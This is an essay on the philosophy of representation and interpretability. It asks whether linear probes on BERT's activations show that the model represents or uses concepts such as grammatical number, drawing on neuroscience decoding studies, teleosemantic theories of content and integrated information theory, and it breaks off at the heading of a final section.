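Suppose that BERT does use an activation at the gap to make the verb agree with its subject. Does that activation mean "singular"? Many philosophers think that carrying information and being used are most of what this requires. They also require that the activation can be wrong, so it must be able to represent the subject as singular even when the subject is plural. None of this requires consciousness. Neuroscientists face the same question when they train probes on brain activity.

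### The decoder's dictum

In a typical experiment, people lie in a brain scanner and look at stripes tilted one way or another. The scanner measures activity in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers train a linear classifier to predict the tilt from the activity in these voxels, much as a probe predicts grammatical number from the 768 values in one of BERT's activations.

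Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise an inference that often follows, which they call the *decoder's dictum*: if someone can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. By "represents" they mean only that the pattern carries the information and plays a role in the brain because of it. They reconstruct the case for the dictum roughly like this:

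1. Successful decoding shows that the activity carries information.
2. If the brain encodes information in patterns of activity, there must be some way to decode it.
3. A pattern represents information if it carries that information in a format that the rest of the brain can use.
4. A neuron can add up weighted inputs, so a linear classifier is a fair stand-in for the brain's own decoding.
5. Whatever a linear classifier can decode is therefore probably represented.

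This resembles the argument that a language model uses a concept if a linear classifier can decode it from the model's activations. Both arguments have the same weak point. A neuron could do what the classifier does, but that doesn't mean any neuron does. Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because they use any difference between the experimental conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

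Their best evidence comes from vision. Most cells in area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1, the primary visual cortex. Yet when Seymour and colleagues (2009) decoded motion from brain scans, they got 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Someone relying on these scores would wrongly conclude that V1 is the area more specialized for motion. Failed decoding can also mislead. Dubois and colleagues (2015) couldn't decode face identity from scans of certain areas in macaque brains, although single-neuron recordings show that those areas represent it strongly.

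Some of this evidence reflects how coarse brain scans are. A voxel is usually more than 2 mm across, too large to pick out the columns of cells that respond to a particular tilt, so nobody is sure why tilt can be decoded from V1. This problem doesn't arise for BERT, because researchers can read every activation exactly. But probes on neural networks also exploit any information that helps them decode a concept, whether or not the network uses it, as Emneby and colleagues showed with a toy transformer.

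### Tying the decoder to behaviour

One way to strengthen the inference is to check whether decoding goes along with behaviour. Williams and colleagues (2007) scanned people who were telling shapes apart, and could decode the shape's category from two parts of the visual cortex. Decoding from the lateral occipital cortex worked only when people answered correctly, while decoding from the other part worked equally well when they made mistakes. This suggests that only the lateral occipital cortex supplied information for the answers, but Ritchie and colleagues don't think it's enough to show that the brain uses the decoded information, because that information might only correlate with what the brain uses.

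They propose adding a psychological model of how the activity leads to the response. In a standard model of decisions, people respond faster when the evidence lies further from the boundary between two answers. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues found this pattern in brain data. People categorised what they saw faster when the activity was further from a classifier's boundary. The classifier had learned only from the categories, so its training did not guarantee this result.

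For BERT, the equivalent would be a stronger preference for "opens" over "open" when the activation lies further on the singular side of the probe's boundary. That would be better evidence than accuracy alone, but an unused copy of the information could show the same correlation if it shared the noise of the copy that BERT uses. Ritchie and colleagues accept that results like these only "point the way forward". With a neural network, it is easy to go further and intervene.

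Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, defend decoding on narrower grounds. Linear decodability shows that a downstream neuron with enough of the right inputs could read the information out, so it is evidence about the information's format. The retina, for example, carries information about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, but in a tangled form. A linear classifier could learn to recognise particular pictures from retinal activity, but we shouldn't expect it to work on new cats and dogs. If it does work on new animals in a later brain area, the visual system has put the information into a more usable form along the way. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also say that decoding reveals the products of the brain's computation and not the process, so their claim is much weaker than the dictum.

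In the review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things people mean by "representation": states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable form, and states that the system actually uses. They class linear decoding as a test of usability, and they think each concept suits a different kind of research.

That seems to be how scientists use the word, but if representing something only meant carrying information about it, a representation could never be wrong. Baker and colleagues imagine someone who wears glasses that flip the image and so reaches left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents where the object is, yet its activity carries as much information about the object's location as anyone else's does.

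A classifier's mistakes can't show that the brain has misrepresented something. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard imagine a set of pictures in which all the living things are small and all the non-living things are large. A classifier for life and a classifier for size would work equally well on the same brain activity. Suppose a picture of a cow is then added, and the brain's response to it falls on the "non-living" side. If the pattern represents life, something has gone wrong, but if it represents size, the response is correct, because cows are large. More varied pictures would separate life from size, though some other correlated property might remain. The mistake could also be the classifier's rather than the brain's.

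### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns the philosophers' requirements into tests that use probes. An activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the activation could misrepresent the property.

The tests need a way to tell how later layers read the activation, which nobody knows directly. Harding therefore uses a set of stand-ins: all the successful probes that are plausible models of what the later layers do, such as small linear ones. If g is one of these probes and a(h) is the edited activation, the tests are:

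- **Information.** Some probe predicts the property well on new inputs.
- **Use.** An edit makes every stand-in less certain about the property, so that H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)), and the network's output gets worse.
- **Misrepresentation.** An edit moves every stand-in's answer closer to the true label, and the network's output gets better.

Both edits must leave the probes' predictions about other properties roughly unchanged. Nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property, so Harding treats representation as a matter of degree.

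In Harding's invented example, BERT has had extra training to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Perhaps BERT has encoded "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes", which would put two verbs in a row. A researcher could test this explanation as follows:

1. Train probes for part of speech and check that they work on new sentences.
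2. Make the part of speech harder to read from BERT's activations, and check that its judgements get worse.
3. Apply the probes to "waltzes" in the rejected sentence. If the explanation is right, they should answer "verb".
4. Edit the activation so that the probes move towards "noun", without changing their answers about anything else, such as the part of speech of "danced".
5. Let BERT finish, and see whether it now gives "grammatical" a higher probability.

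Harding measures the distance from the true label with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here equals the probe's training penalty. If a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.2 before the edit and 0.9 after it, the distance falls from 2.32 bits to 0.15. If the edit also makes BERT more likely to accept the sentence, then by Harding's definition the activation misrepresented "waltzes". If it doesn't, an error about the word at that layer probably doesn't explain why BERT rejected the sentence.

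Harding asks what BERT would do if it had encoded this word correctly. Swapping in an activation from another sentence would be a slightly different test. It would show what BERT does with its encoding from that sentence, which could also be wrong.

The closest real experiment is by Giulianelli and colleagues, who improved a recurrent network's verb agreement by adjusting its activations. Before intervening, they compared sentences where the network predicted the right verb with sentences where it predicted the wrong one. In the second layer's main activations, probes for number were about 90% accurate when the verb was right and 62% accurate when it was wrong. In sentences with a misleading noun between subject and verb, the probes did worse than chance after that noun if the network went on to predict the wrong verb. This suggests that the network had often encoded the wrong number. Giulianelli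 and colleagues say instead that the information had gone, but lost information would give scores near 50%. The below-chance scores, together with the improvement after the adjustment, are decent evidence of misrepresentation in Harding's sense.

The definition misses errors that don't make the output worse. In "the boy with the keys opened the door", the past-tense verb is the same for singular and plural subjects. If BERT encoded "boy" as plural there, correcting the error wouldn't improve the verb, so the error wouldn't qualify as a misrepresentation. In a later version of the paper, Harding avoids this problem by explaining that a representation is incorrect if it leads later layers to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. This usually makes the output worse, but it doesn't have to.

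### What fixes the content

Harding decides what counts as a better output by stipulating the task. Philosophers who want to explain meaning without relying on an observer need another standard, and many appeal to biological function. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, they usually take an item's function to be the effect it was selected for. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if it is too damaged to do so. Similarly, a state can have the function of carrying certain information and fail to carry it. Selection can happen through learning as well as evolution, so these theories can apply to a trained network.

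Fred Dretske argues that a state represents a condition if it has the function of indicating that condition, and that this function makes error possible. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating fuel, so it can be wrong if sediment in the tank makes the needle stick. Spots on someone's face can indicate measles, but they don't have that function, so if the person doesn't have measles, the spots never meant measles. Learning can give a state this function by giving it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. On this account, an activation at BERT's gap would mean "singular subject" if training had let it control the verb because it indicated singular subjects.

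Ruth Millikan looks instead at the "consumer" of a state, the mechanism that responds to it. When one monkey gives an alarm call, the consumers are the monkeys that hear it. According to *Teleosemantics* (2016), their behaviour determines what the call means, because the call is true when their response would help them survive. In BERT, the consumers are the later layers that raise the probability of "opens". The activation means that the subject is singular, because "opens" is the right verb when the subject is singular.

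In Nicholas Shea's theory, as Harding summarises it, a component represents a property if it carries information about that property and the information helps to explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. Choosing the right verb is plausibly part of BERT's task function, and information about the subject's number helps to explain how BERT does it. An unused copy of the same information would not help to explain this, so it would not represent number, however well a probe could read it.

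BERT could represent number under all three accounts, but the accounts can differ on what a particular state represents. A network might choose verbs by tracking the number of the nearest noun, which usually matches the subject's. After "the boy with the keys", its state would signal "plural" and it would choose the wrong verb.

On Millikan's account the state is false, because the layers that determine the verb succeed only if the state matches the subject's number. A follower of Dretske could say that the state correctly represents the number of "keys" and that later layers use it for the wrong purpose. Shea would ask which correlation explains the network's success in ordinary text. That correlation is probably the one with the subject's number, since the nearest noun helps only when it has the same number as the subject. An intervention could show how the state affects the verb, but not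 which of these descriptions is correct.

### Information that keeps a system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, want a definition that needs neither a goal chosen by an observer nor a history of selection. They define *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep itself in existence. To measure it, they compare what happens to a system with what would happen if someone scrambled its correlations with its surroundings:

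value of information = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

V is the system's *viability* after a chosen length of time, defined as the negative of the entropy of the system's state. The definition uses entropy because living things must stay in a small range of orderly states to survive.

Their clearest example is birds that hide food. Swapping the birds between forests leaves them with memories that no longer match where the food is. More of them die over the following year, so the information was valuable. Swapping rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many crumble into dust. A hurricane moved to a different patch of warm ocean under cool air is also about as likely to last the next hour.

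The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of correlation that can remain without lowering viability. Suppose a bird's brain carries 5 bits of information about the forest, and scrambling 2 of them doesn't affect its survival, but scrambling any more does. Then the amount of semantic information is 3 bits. The value of information can also be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

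By this standard, the grammatical number of "boy" has no meaning for BERT. Scrambling it would produce wrong verbs, but the computer would run just as well. The result might be different over several years, because people stop using models that make mistakes, but BERT's survival would then depend on what people want from it.

The definition doesn't depend on a goal set from outside the system, but the researcher still has to choose the system's boundary and the length of time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing them to maximise the measures of semantic information. A bigger problem is that survival seems too narrow a standard for meaning. Knowing who won a chess match in 1972 surely means something to the person who knows it, even if it doesn't help them live longer.

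### Is the function assigned from outside?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that if an observer gives a system its goal, the resulting information has meaning for the observer and not for the system. This objection seems to apply to Harding's stipulated task, and Harding accepts that representation, on this account, is relative to the task. The objection might also seem to apply to any appeal to BERT's training, since engineers chose what to train it on.

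The reply is that selection by training is a fact about the network's history, whether or not anyone now describes BERT as representing number. Training changed BERT's weights in ways that reduced its errors, and some of those changes made grammatical number available at the gap and caused it to control which verb form BERT predicts. The engineers chose the task of predicting hidden words, but they didn't choose to have any activation encode number. Similarly, shepherds had their own reasons for breeding dogs that herd sheep, but it would be odd to conclude that a sheepdog's perception of sheep has meaning only for the shepherd.

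This reply answers the charge that the function exists only in an observer's interpretation, but it is less clear that it explains how meaning could arise where there was none before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory meant to explain this can't rest on functions that depend on someone's intentions, and the engineers had intentions when they chose the training task. A defender can answer that those intentions explain why the training took place, while the errors that training reduced explain which internal states survived.

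Current language models also have a more complicated history. As Harding notes, they go through several stages of training with different objectives, and it's unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count as part of that history. Grammatical number is an easy case because it is a property of the text itself. We need a further argument to show that an activation in a network trained only on text can represent something in the world, such as the city of Oslo.

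A harder objection is that a system's history may not determine what it represents. Philosophers discuss Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a person that comes into existence by chance. A similar case would be a computer whose memory filled, by chance, with exactly BERT's weights. This copy would choose "opens" whenever BERT does and respond identically to every probe and intervention. Yet nothing in its history gave its activations a function, so on Dretske's and Millikan's accounts they would represent nothing.

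*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) finds Shea's theory helpful because it doesn't require functions to come from biological evolution. That helps with BERT, which acquired its abilities through learning, but not with the accidental twin, which has learned nothing.

Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, writes that such theories are controversial because of this dependence on the past, and that their ability to explain error is an advantage. The two are connected because, in these theories, the past sets the standard a state can fail to meet. If the twin's activations mean the same as BERT's, the standard must come from something the two networks share now. Integrated information theory also considers only the present system, but it bases meaning on intrinsic causal structure rather than function.

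## The argument that meaning is an intrinsic cause-effect structure

According to integrated information theory (IIT), an exact duplicate of a person that formed by chance would have experiences with the same meanings as the original's, because meaning depends only on how a system is built and what state it is in now. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi argue for this with a story. Alice sees a house on fire, worries about her cat, and texts Bob, who imagines the fire. An engineer can work out how many bits the text contains, but that number doesn't explain why the fire means something to Alice. Their argument runs roughly like this:

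1. Shannon information has no meaning of its own.
2. If brain activity is only a code, its meaning has to come from someone who interprets the code.
3. Alice's experience has meaning for her without any outside interpreter.
4. That meaning must therefore be a property of her own brain in its present state.
5. The property is the cause-effect structure that IIT defines.

Shannon accepted the claim about his measure. The claim about codes leaves out functional accounts such as Dretske's and Millikan's, which find a source of meaning in what a state was selected to do, and this doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi would reply that Alice's experience has its meaning "here and now", whatever her brain did before or will do next. Whether the functional accounts undermine their argument therefore depends largely on what they mean by "meaning".

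### Is the feeling the meaning?

The argument defines meaning as the way an experience feels to its subject ("the feeling is the meaning"). On this view, the meaning of the burning house for Alice is what it is like for her to see it and worry about the cat.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi support their argument with two examples of brain activity that carries information but, they conclude, has no meaning. Researchers can decode sensory, motor, cognitive and even emotional variables from the cerebellum, which has about four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex. Yet a person can lose the whole cerebellum with little change in what they experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem not only carry information about blood pressure but also use it to regulate blood pressure, and people don't feel this happening.

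The blood pressure example can also be used against the argument. Suppose a faulty sensor in an artery signals low pressure when the pressure is high, and the brainstem raises the pressure further. It seems natural to say that the brainstem's state was wrong about the blood pressure. The state carries information that the brain uses, and it can be wrong, so it seems to mean something even though it involves no conscious experience.

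Zaeemzadeh and Tononi hold that a world without conscious subjects would contain no meaning, so they could answer that the brainstem's state gets this meaning only from a physician's understanding. But that answer assumes that meaning requires feeling, which is the point in dispute.

They also describe a case where words transmit information without conveying the speaker's meaning. Whenever one person thinks and says "gnat", the other hears and thinks "tang", and every other word is mismatched just as consistently. No Shannon information is lost, since each word picks out exactly one thought, but the listener thinks of a sharp taste instead of an insect. The example doesn't favour IIT over functional accounts, though, because the listener would also act on the wrong thing.

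So the claim that experience has meaning for its subject is plausible if "meaning" is felt content, but it doesn't show that unfelt states represent nothing. Even if felt content doesn't depend on an observer, the brain's present state may not be enough to determine it. Digestion doesn't depend on an observer either, but it takes hours, and no single state of the stomach amounts to digestion. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also need the claim that an experience is complete at each moment.

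### Axioms about experience and requirements on matter

IIT starts from axioms, which are properties that its supporters consider true of every conceivable experience. Each axiom has a matching postulate, which turns it into a requirement on the physical system that has the experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) begins with the axiom that experience exists. The matching postulate is that the system must have cause-effect power, meaning that its units can affect things and be affected. Five more pairs of axioms and postulates follow.

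| Axiom | What it says of an experience | What the postulate requires of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself | It has causes and effects within itself |
| Information | It is this specific one | Its present state selects one specific cause and effect |
| Integration | It is a whole | It does this as a whole, not as separate parts |
| Exclusion | It is definite, with no more and no less in it | It consists of one definite set of units |
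| Composition | It has parts bound together in a structure | Its subsets have their own causes and effects, which can overlap |

In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) defend each axiom by trying to conceive of its opposite. If one person experienced the left side of a bedroom and another the right side, there would be two experiences, each whole. But we can conceive of experiences without emotion, a sense of self or even space, so none of these is an axiom.

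Some critics deny that the axioms are self-evident. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, are sympathetic to IIT and consider exclusion a reasonable assumption, but they don't think it is obvious from introspection. Tononi and Boly reply that nobody can conceive of an experience that is indefinite and "not all it is". That may be true, but it is close to a tautology, whereas the exclusion postulate implies that no smaller or larger set of units overlapping with Alice's can have an experience of its own. If some of the neurons behind Alice's experience also had a smaller experience, hers would presumably feel just as definite to her, so introspection can't rule this out.

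Exclusion may also conflict with intrinsicality. Whether a set of neurons is conscious depends partly on whether an overlapping set is more integrated, and therefore on matter outside the set. Mørch (2019) considers this inconsistent with an experience existing for itself. Barrett and colleagues answer that intrinsicality need only mean that consciousness doesn't depend on an observer's point of view, which seems a reasonable reply.

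Albantakis and colleagues call the step from axioms to postulates an "inference to a good explanation". It isn't a deduction, so someone could accept every axiom and still doubt the postulates' physical requirements.

### A loop and a chain

The formulas are easiest to follow with two units, A and B, that can each be on or off. In the *loop*, each unit takes the other's previous state at every step. In the *chain*, B copies A, but a coin flip sets A, so B has no effect on A.

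The calculation starts from a table of transition probabilities. To build it, someone puts the system into each of its possible states and records how likely every next state is. This is an intervention, like those researchers perform on activations, but it covers every possible state, including ones that never occur in ordinary runs.

Let s be the present state and s′ a possible next state. The power of s over s′ is

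intrinsic information = p(s′ | s) log₂ [ p(s′ | s) / p(s′) ]

where p(s′) is the probability of s′ averaged over all starting states, counted equally. The unit is the *ibit*. The logarithm measures how far s raises the probability of s′ above chance, and the factor in front lowers the score if s leaves other next states likely. The system's effect is the s′ with the highest score. A similar formula picks out its most strongly specified cause, the previous state.

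If A is on and B is off in the loop, the next state is certain to be A off and B on. That state would have a probability of 1/4 by chance, so the intrinsic information of the effect is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 ibits. Only one previous state could have led to the present one, so the intrinsic information of the cause is also 2 ibits.

The next calculation tests whether the system does this as a whole. We cut connections by replacing their signals with random noise, and measure the loss:

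φ = p(s′ | s) log₂ [ p(s′ | s) / p_cut(s′ | s) ]

The system's integrated information, φs, is the smaller of the cause-side and effect-side losses from cutting the system at its weakest point. The weakest point is the cut with the smallest loss relative to its maximum possible loss, which equals the number of possible connections the cut severs.

A cut can sever connections in one direction and leave those in the other intact. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) explains why. A unit that receives signals but never sends any can't help determine the states of the others, so it isn't really part of the whole. Cutting its outputs reveals this, because it has none and so nothing changes, but cutting its inputs would hide it.

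| System | Direction cut | Probability of s′ before and after | Loss in ibits | Loss per possible connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | B to A | 1 → 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Loop | Both | 1 → 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| Chain | A to B | 1/2 → 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chain | B to A | 1/2 → 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

In the loop, every cut loses 1 ibit per connection. The rule for ties selects the cut with the largest total loss, so φs is 2 ibits. In the chain, cutting from B to A changes nothing, so φs is 0 and the chain isn't one system by IIT's standard, even though B's next state carries a full bit of Shannon information about A's present state.

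In IIT, a set of units is a *complex* if its φs is higher than that of any overlapping set, and only complexes have experiences. The loop is a complex because neither A nor B has a φs above 0 by itself. Marshall and colleagues found three complexes in a network of eight units: a cluster of five with a φs of 0.12, a pair with 0.06, and a single unit, strongly connected to itself, with 0.49.

### The same loop two years later

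In the 2023 version of IIT, the loop has the highest φs possible for two units. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi revised the formula in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025), and a perfect loop now has a φs of 0.

They reason that an experimenter can put a perfect copier into different states and see that each has a different outcome, but the system left to itself has only one possible next state. It has no alternatives, so it can't make a difference to itself. They therefore require *differentiation*, defined on the effect side as

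differentiation = −log₂ p(s′ | s)

This measure is 0 if the next state is certain. There is a matching measure for causes, and φs can't exceed either one, so a system now has to be somewhat unpredictable to score above 0. The table gives φs for loops in which each unit copies the other with a given accuracy.

| Copying accuracy | φs, 2023 formula | φs, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 0 |
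| 90% | 1.37 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

If each unit copies correctly 90% of the time, for example, the probability that both copies are right is 0.81. The old formula gives 0.81 × log₂(0.81/0.25) = 1.37, and differentiation is −log₂ 0.81 = 0.30. The revised score peaks at about 0.75 ibits, when each unit copies correctly about 77% of the time.

The revision kept the same axioms but took the loop from the highest possible score to none, so the axioms evidently don't determine the formula. Supporters can say that the revision corrects a poor translation of the postulates, which is how theories normally improve. But Barrett and colleagues argue that even after a successful repair of the mathematics, someone would have to prove that no other algorithm fits the axioms.

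### From a complex to its structure

φs shows whether a set of units forms a whole. Meaning is supposed to come from the *cause-effect structure*, which has two kinds of component. A *distinction* is a subset of the units together with the cause and effect that it specifies within the complex, provided that these don't reduce to the work of smaller parts. A *relation* is an overlap between causes or effects that involve the same units in the same states.

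Under the 2023 formulas, the perfect loop has a very small structure. If A is on, B must have been on one step ago and will be on one step from now. That cause and effect form a distinction worth 1 ibit. B similarly specifies a distinction about A, also worth 1 ibit. The pair specifies nothing beyond what the units specify separately, so it adds no distinction. A's cause and effect overlap because both involve B in the same state, and this overlap is a relation worth another ibit. B's cause and effect overlap in the same way, which adds 1 more. The sum over all distinctions and relations, written Φ ("big phi"), is 4 ibits.

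With the right wiring, even a small network can specify a very large cause-effect structure. Albantakis and colleagues compared six-unit networks in the same state. In a one-way ring, only single units specify distinctions, and there are few relations. A lattice of specialised units has 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452 ibits.

Space is the best illustration of how such a structure could amount to a meaning. Barrett and colleagues describe how Haun and Tononi (2019) explain why a visual scene looks extended, using a grid of units that are each connected to their neighbours. Splitting a connected patch of the grid in two always cuts a link, so each patch specifies a distinction. A set of units with a gap in it specifies nothing as a whole, because it can be split at the gap without cutting any links. Without any outside label marking the grid as standing for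 space, its patches overlap in the same pattern as the spots we can pick out in a visual scene, with some lying inside others and some partly covering each other.

The idea is impressive, and Barrett and colleagues note that no other major theory of consciousness has an account of this kind. But space suits this approach unusually well, because being extended plausibly consists of relations among parts. It is harder to see what pattern of overlaps would be the meaning of "fire" or "cat", and accounts of objects and colours are still in progress.

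Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a grid of logic gates that are all switched off can have as high a Φ as we like if it is large enough. Barrett and colleagues reply that this grid would experience only an empty expanse that never changes, so its consciousness would be minimal despite its high Φ. That makes the result less absurd, but it doesn't help Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, because they use Φ to measure the amount of meaning, and a large enough grid would then contain more meaning than Alice's view of the fire.

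### Structures that nobody can compute

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi concede that nobody can work out the full structure of a large system, because there are too many candidate systems, partitions, distinctions and relations to check. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) describes the search for the weakest cut alone as taking on the order of n! steps for n units. For 20 units, n! is already about 2.4 billion billion, and a brain has tens of billions of neurons.

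This objection isn't decisive. Alice's brain could have a definite cause-effect structure even if we can never write it down, just as each molecule in a glass of water has a path even though nobody can calculate every path.

Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ isn't even well defined for real physical systems, a more serious problem that a faster computer wouldn't solve. The formulas require the probability of the next state given the present state alone. Suppose we describe each neuron only as firing or silent in the current millisecond. A neuron that fired a moment earlier is less likely to fire next than one that has been silent for a while, so the present state alone doesn't determine the probability the formulas require.

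A defender might choose a more detailed description that includes whatever the neuron retains from its past. But IIT requires comparing all possible descriptions, from particles to brain regions and over every length of time, and some of them will have this problem. Treating all histories as equally likely doesn't always help, because the answer may never settle on one value as the histories get longer. The formulas also start from a uniform distribution over states, but no such distribution exists for an unbounded continuous quantity, which is how most models treat a neuron's voltage.

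Researchers have therefore computed Φ only for toy systems. The claim that Alice's experience is identical to her brain's cause-effect structure doesn't yet specify a particular structure. Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether a revision could fix this.

### Six contrasts with Shannon information

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi pair each postulate, including existence, with a difference between the two kinds of information.

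| Contrast | Shannon information | Integrated information |
|---|---|---|
| Correlational or causal | Needs only a statistical dependence, as when two units copy a third | Needs effects that show up under intervention |
| Extrinsic or intrinsic | Holds between any source and target someone chooses | Concerns a system's power over itself |
| Generic or specific | Averages over all states | Belongs to the state the system is in |
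| Segregated or integrated | Adds up over independent parts | Is zero for a set of independent parts |
| Additive or definite | Never falls when units are added | Is highest for one definite set of units |
| Holistic or structured | Gives no extra credit to subsets of the whole | Consists of what the subsets specify, and how this overlaps |

Adding a second loop, unconnected to the first, shows how segregated information differs from integrated information. One perfect loop carries 2 bits from its present state to its next, and two loops carry 4. But the φs of the two loops taken together is 0, because cutting between them changes nothing. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three connected units, in which one pair has a φs of 0.17 and adding the third unit lowers it to 0.13.

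The two measures do differ in these ways, but not all of the differences bear on meaning. Intervention studies, which test whether a neural network uses a concept, are also causal, so causality separates IIT from probing but not from those studies. Specificity isn't unique to IIT either, since mutual information has a pointwise version for individual states.

The contrast between extrinsic and intrinsic matters most for the argument, and it is where I think the argument is weakest.

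The formulas measure whether a system has effects within itself, but the conclusion is about what exists *for* the system. A thermostat and a heated room affect each other in a loop, and it isn't obvious that anything exists for them. IIT's supporters connect internal causation to experience by claiming that an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure, and they accept that even tiny complexes have a trace of experience. Their position is consistent, but they assume the link between internal causation and felt meaning instead of establishing it.

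### How a stimulus triggers meaning

If meaning depends only on the system itself, that meaning still needs some connection to things outside the system, such as burning houses. In *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) propose that a stimulus triggers a state in the brain, and the brain's own connections, rather than the stimulus, determine what that state means. Alice could have much the same experience when dreaming of a fire as when seeing one.

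They measure how far a stimulus x is responsible for the state m of some part of the system. Let p be the probability of m given x, and q the probability of m averaged over all possible stimuli, counted equally. If p is at least q, the *triggering coefficient* is

t = log₂(p / q) / log₂(1 / q)

and otherwise it is 0. Suppose a group of neurons enters a certain state with a probability of 0.4 when Alice sees the fire, and 0.1 on average. Then log₂(0.4/0.1) is 2 and log₂(1/0.1) is 3.32, so t is about 0.60. It would be 1 if the fire always produced the state, and 0 if the fire made it no more likely than usual.

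Weighting the components of the cause-effect structure by their coefficients gives the *perceptual richness* of the experience, which is the amount of meaning the stimulus triggered. In a dream, no current stimulus triggers the structure, so perceptual richness is 0 even if Φ is high.

The coefficient measures whether the stimulus caused the state, not whether the meaning fits the stimulus. If a red lamp reliably made Alice see a fire, t would be high even though she was mistaken. Mayner and colleagues address fit separately, through what they call *matching*. They expose a system to a typical series of stimuli from an environment and measure how rich and varied the triggered structures are. They expect a brain adapted to its environment to do well on this measure. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi suggest that connections driven by regular patterns in the world grow stronger while we are awake, and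 that sleep weakens others, until the brain's meanings largely reflect those patterns.

History therefore explains why Alice's fire experiences tend to occur when there are fires, but it plays no part in what they mean. In Dretske's and Millikan's accounts, by contrast, history fixes the content. Without history in that role, IIT has no simple standard for calling a particular experience wrong. Tononi and Boly write of matching "rather than reference or inference", so their notion of meaning addresses a different question from the philosophers' notion of representation, and doesn't just move the standard of correctness elsewhere.

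### What the experiments support

The strongest evidence associated with IIT comes from sending a magnetic pulse into the brain and recording the electrical response. In conscious people, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place, while in deep sleep and under anaesthesia it stays local and uniform. The *perturbational complexity index* measures this difference, and clinicians have used it to assess patients with brain injuries.

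Barrett and colleagues consider these results encouraging and doubt that anyone would have developed the index without IIT. But they object when researchers call it an approximation to Φ, because an approximation needs a well-defined target and a limit on the error, and the index has neither. It is a proxy, as national income is a proxy for living standards. The results also fit weaker versions of IIT, and arguably the rival *global neuronal workspace* theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely.

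A direct test of the two theories, published in *Nature* in 2025, had mixed results. The Cogitate Consortium agreed on predictions in advance with supporters of both theories, then recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at faces, objects and letters. IIT's supporters correctly predicted that activity in the back of the brain would last about as long as the image did, but they also predicted lasting synchronisation between areas there, which the researchers didn't find. Some of the workspace theory's predictions failed too, notably that there would be a burst of activity when the image disappeared.

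Other researchers reject IIT more completely. More than a hundred signed an open letter in 2023 calling it pseudoscience, and a group of critics developed the charge in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. Critics object that experiments test loosely related predictions about the brain rather than the theory's core claims, and that IIT implies panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists almost everywhere in matter. Barrett and colleagues reply that every theory of consciousness looks implausible on close inspection, and that this form of panpsychism is compatible with science.

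"Pseudoscience" seems too harsh for a theory whose supporters committed to a prediction and saw it fail. But the complaint about the core claims is fair. Nobody derived the predictions in the 2025 contest by calculating Φ for a brain, and none concerned whether a feeling is a meaning. Several tests also relied on classifiers trained to decode what people were seeing, so they measured the kind of information that Zaeemzadeh and Tononi say has no intrinsic meaning.

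## Whether using a concept requires intrinsic meaning

If the information that a classifier decodes has no intrinsic meaning, it may seem to follow that a network can't be using it as a concept. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A successful probe shows only that a network's activations carry Shannon information about a concept.
2. Carrying Shannon information about something isn't the same as having meaning.
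3. A network can use a concept only if the concept has intrinsic meaning for it.
4. So a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

The argument's conclusion, that a probe's success doesn't establish use, is true and follows from the premises. If use requires meaning, then evidence that establishes use must also establish meaning, and Shannon information can't establish meaning. But the premise that use requires meaning is false in the sense of "use" that researchers test, and the conclusion doesn't need it.

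### Reaching the conclusion without meaning

The claim about probes is nearly right. A linear probe also shows that the information is easy to extract, but not that later layers extract it.

The claim about meaning is true if read as "information doesn't guarantee meaning" but false if read as "whatever carries Shannon information lacks meaning." Even on IIT's account, the activity in Alice's cortex carries plenty of Shannon information about the burning house and also has meaning for her. So the first two steps show at most that a probe doesn't settle whether the network's activations have meaning.

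A probe that decodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural from layer 6 of BERT would score the same even if the later layers ignored that information, so its score can't show whether they use it. People can accept this argument whether they think a thermostat's states have meaning or only a brain's do.

### Cases where use and meaning come apart

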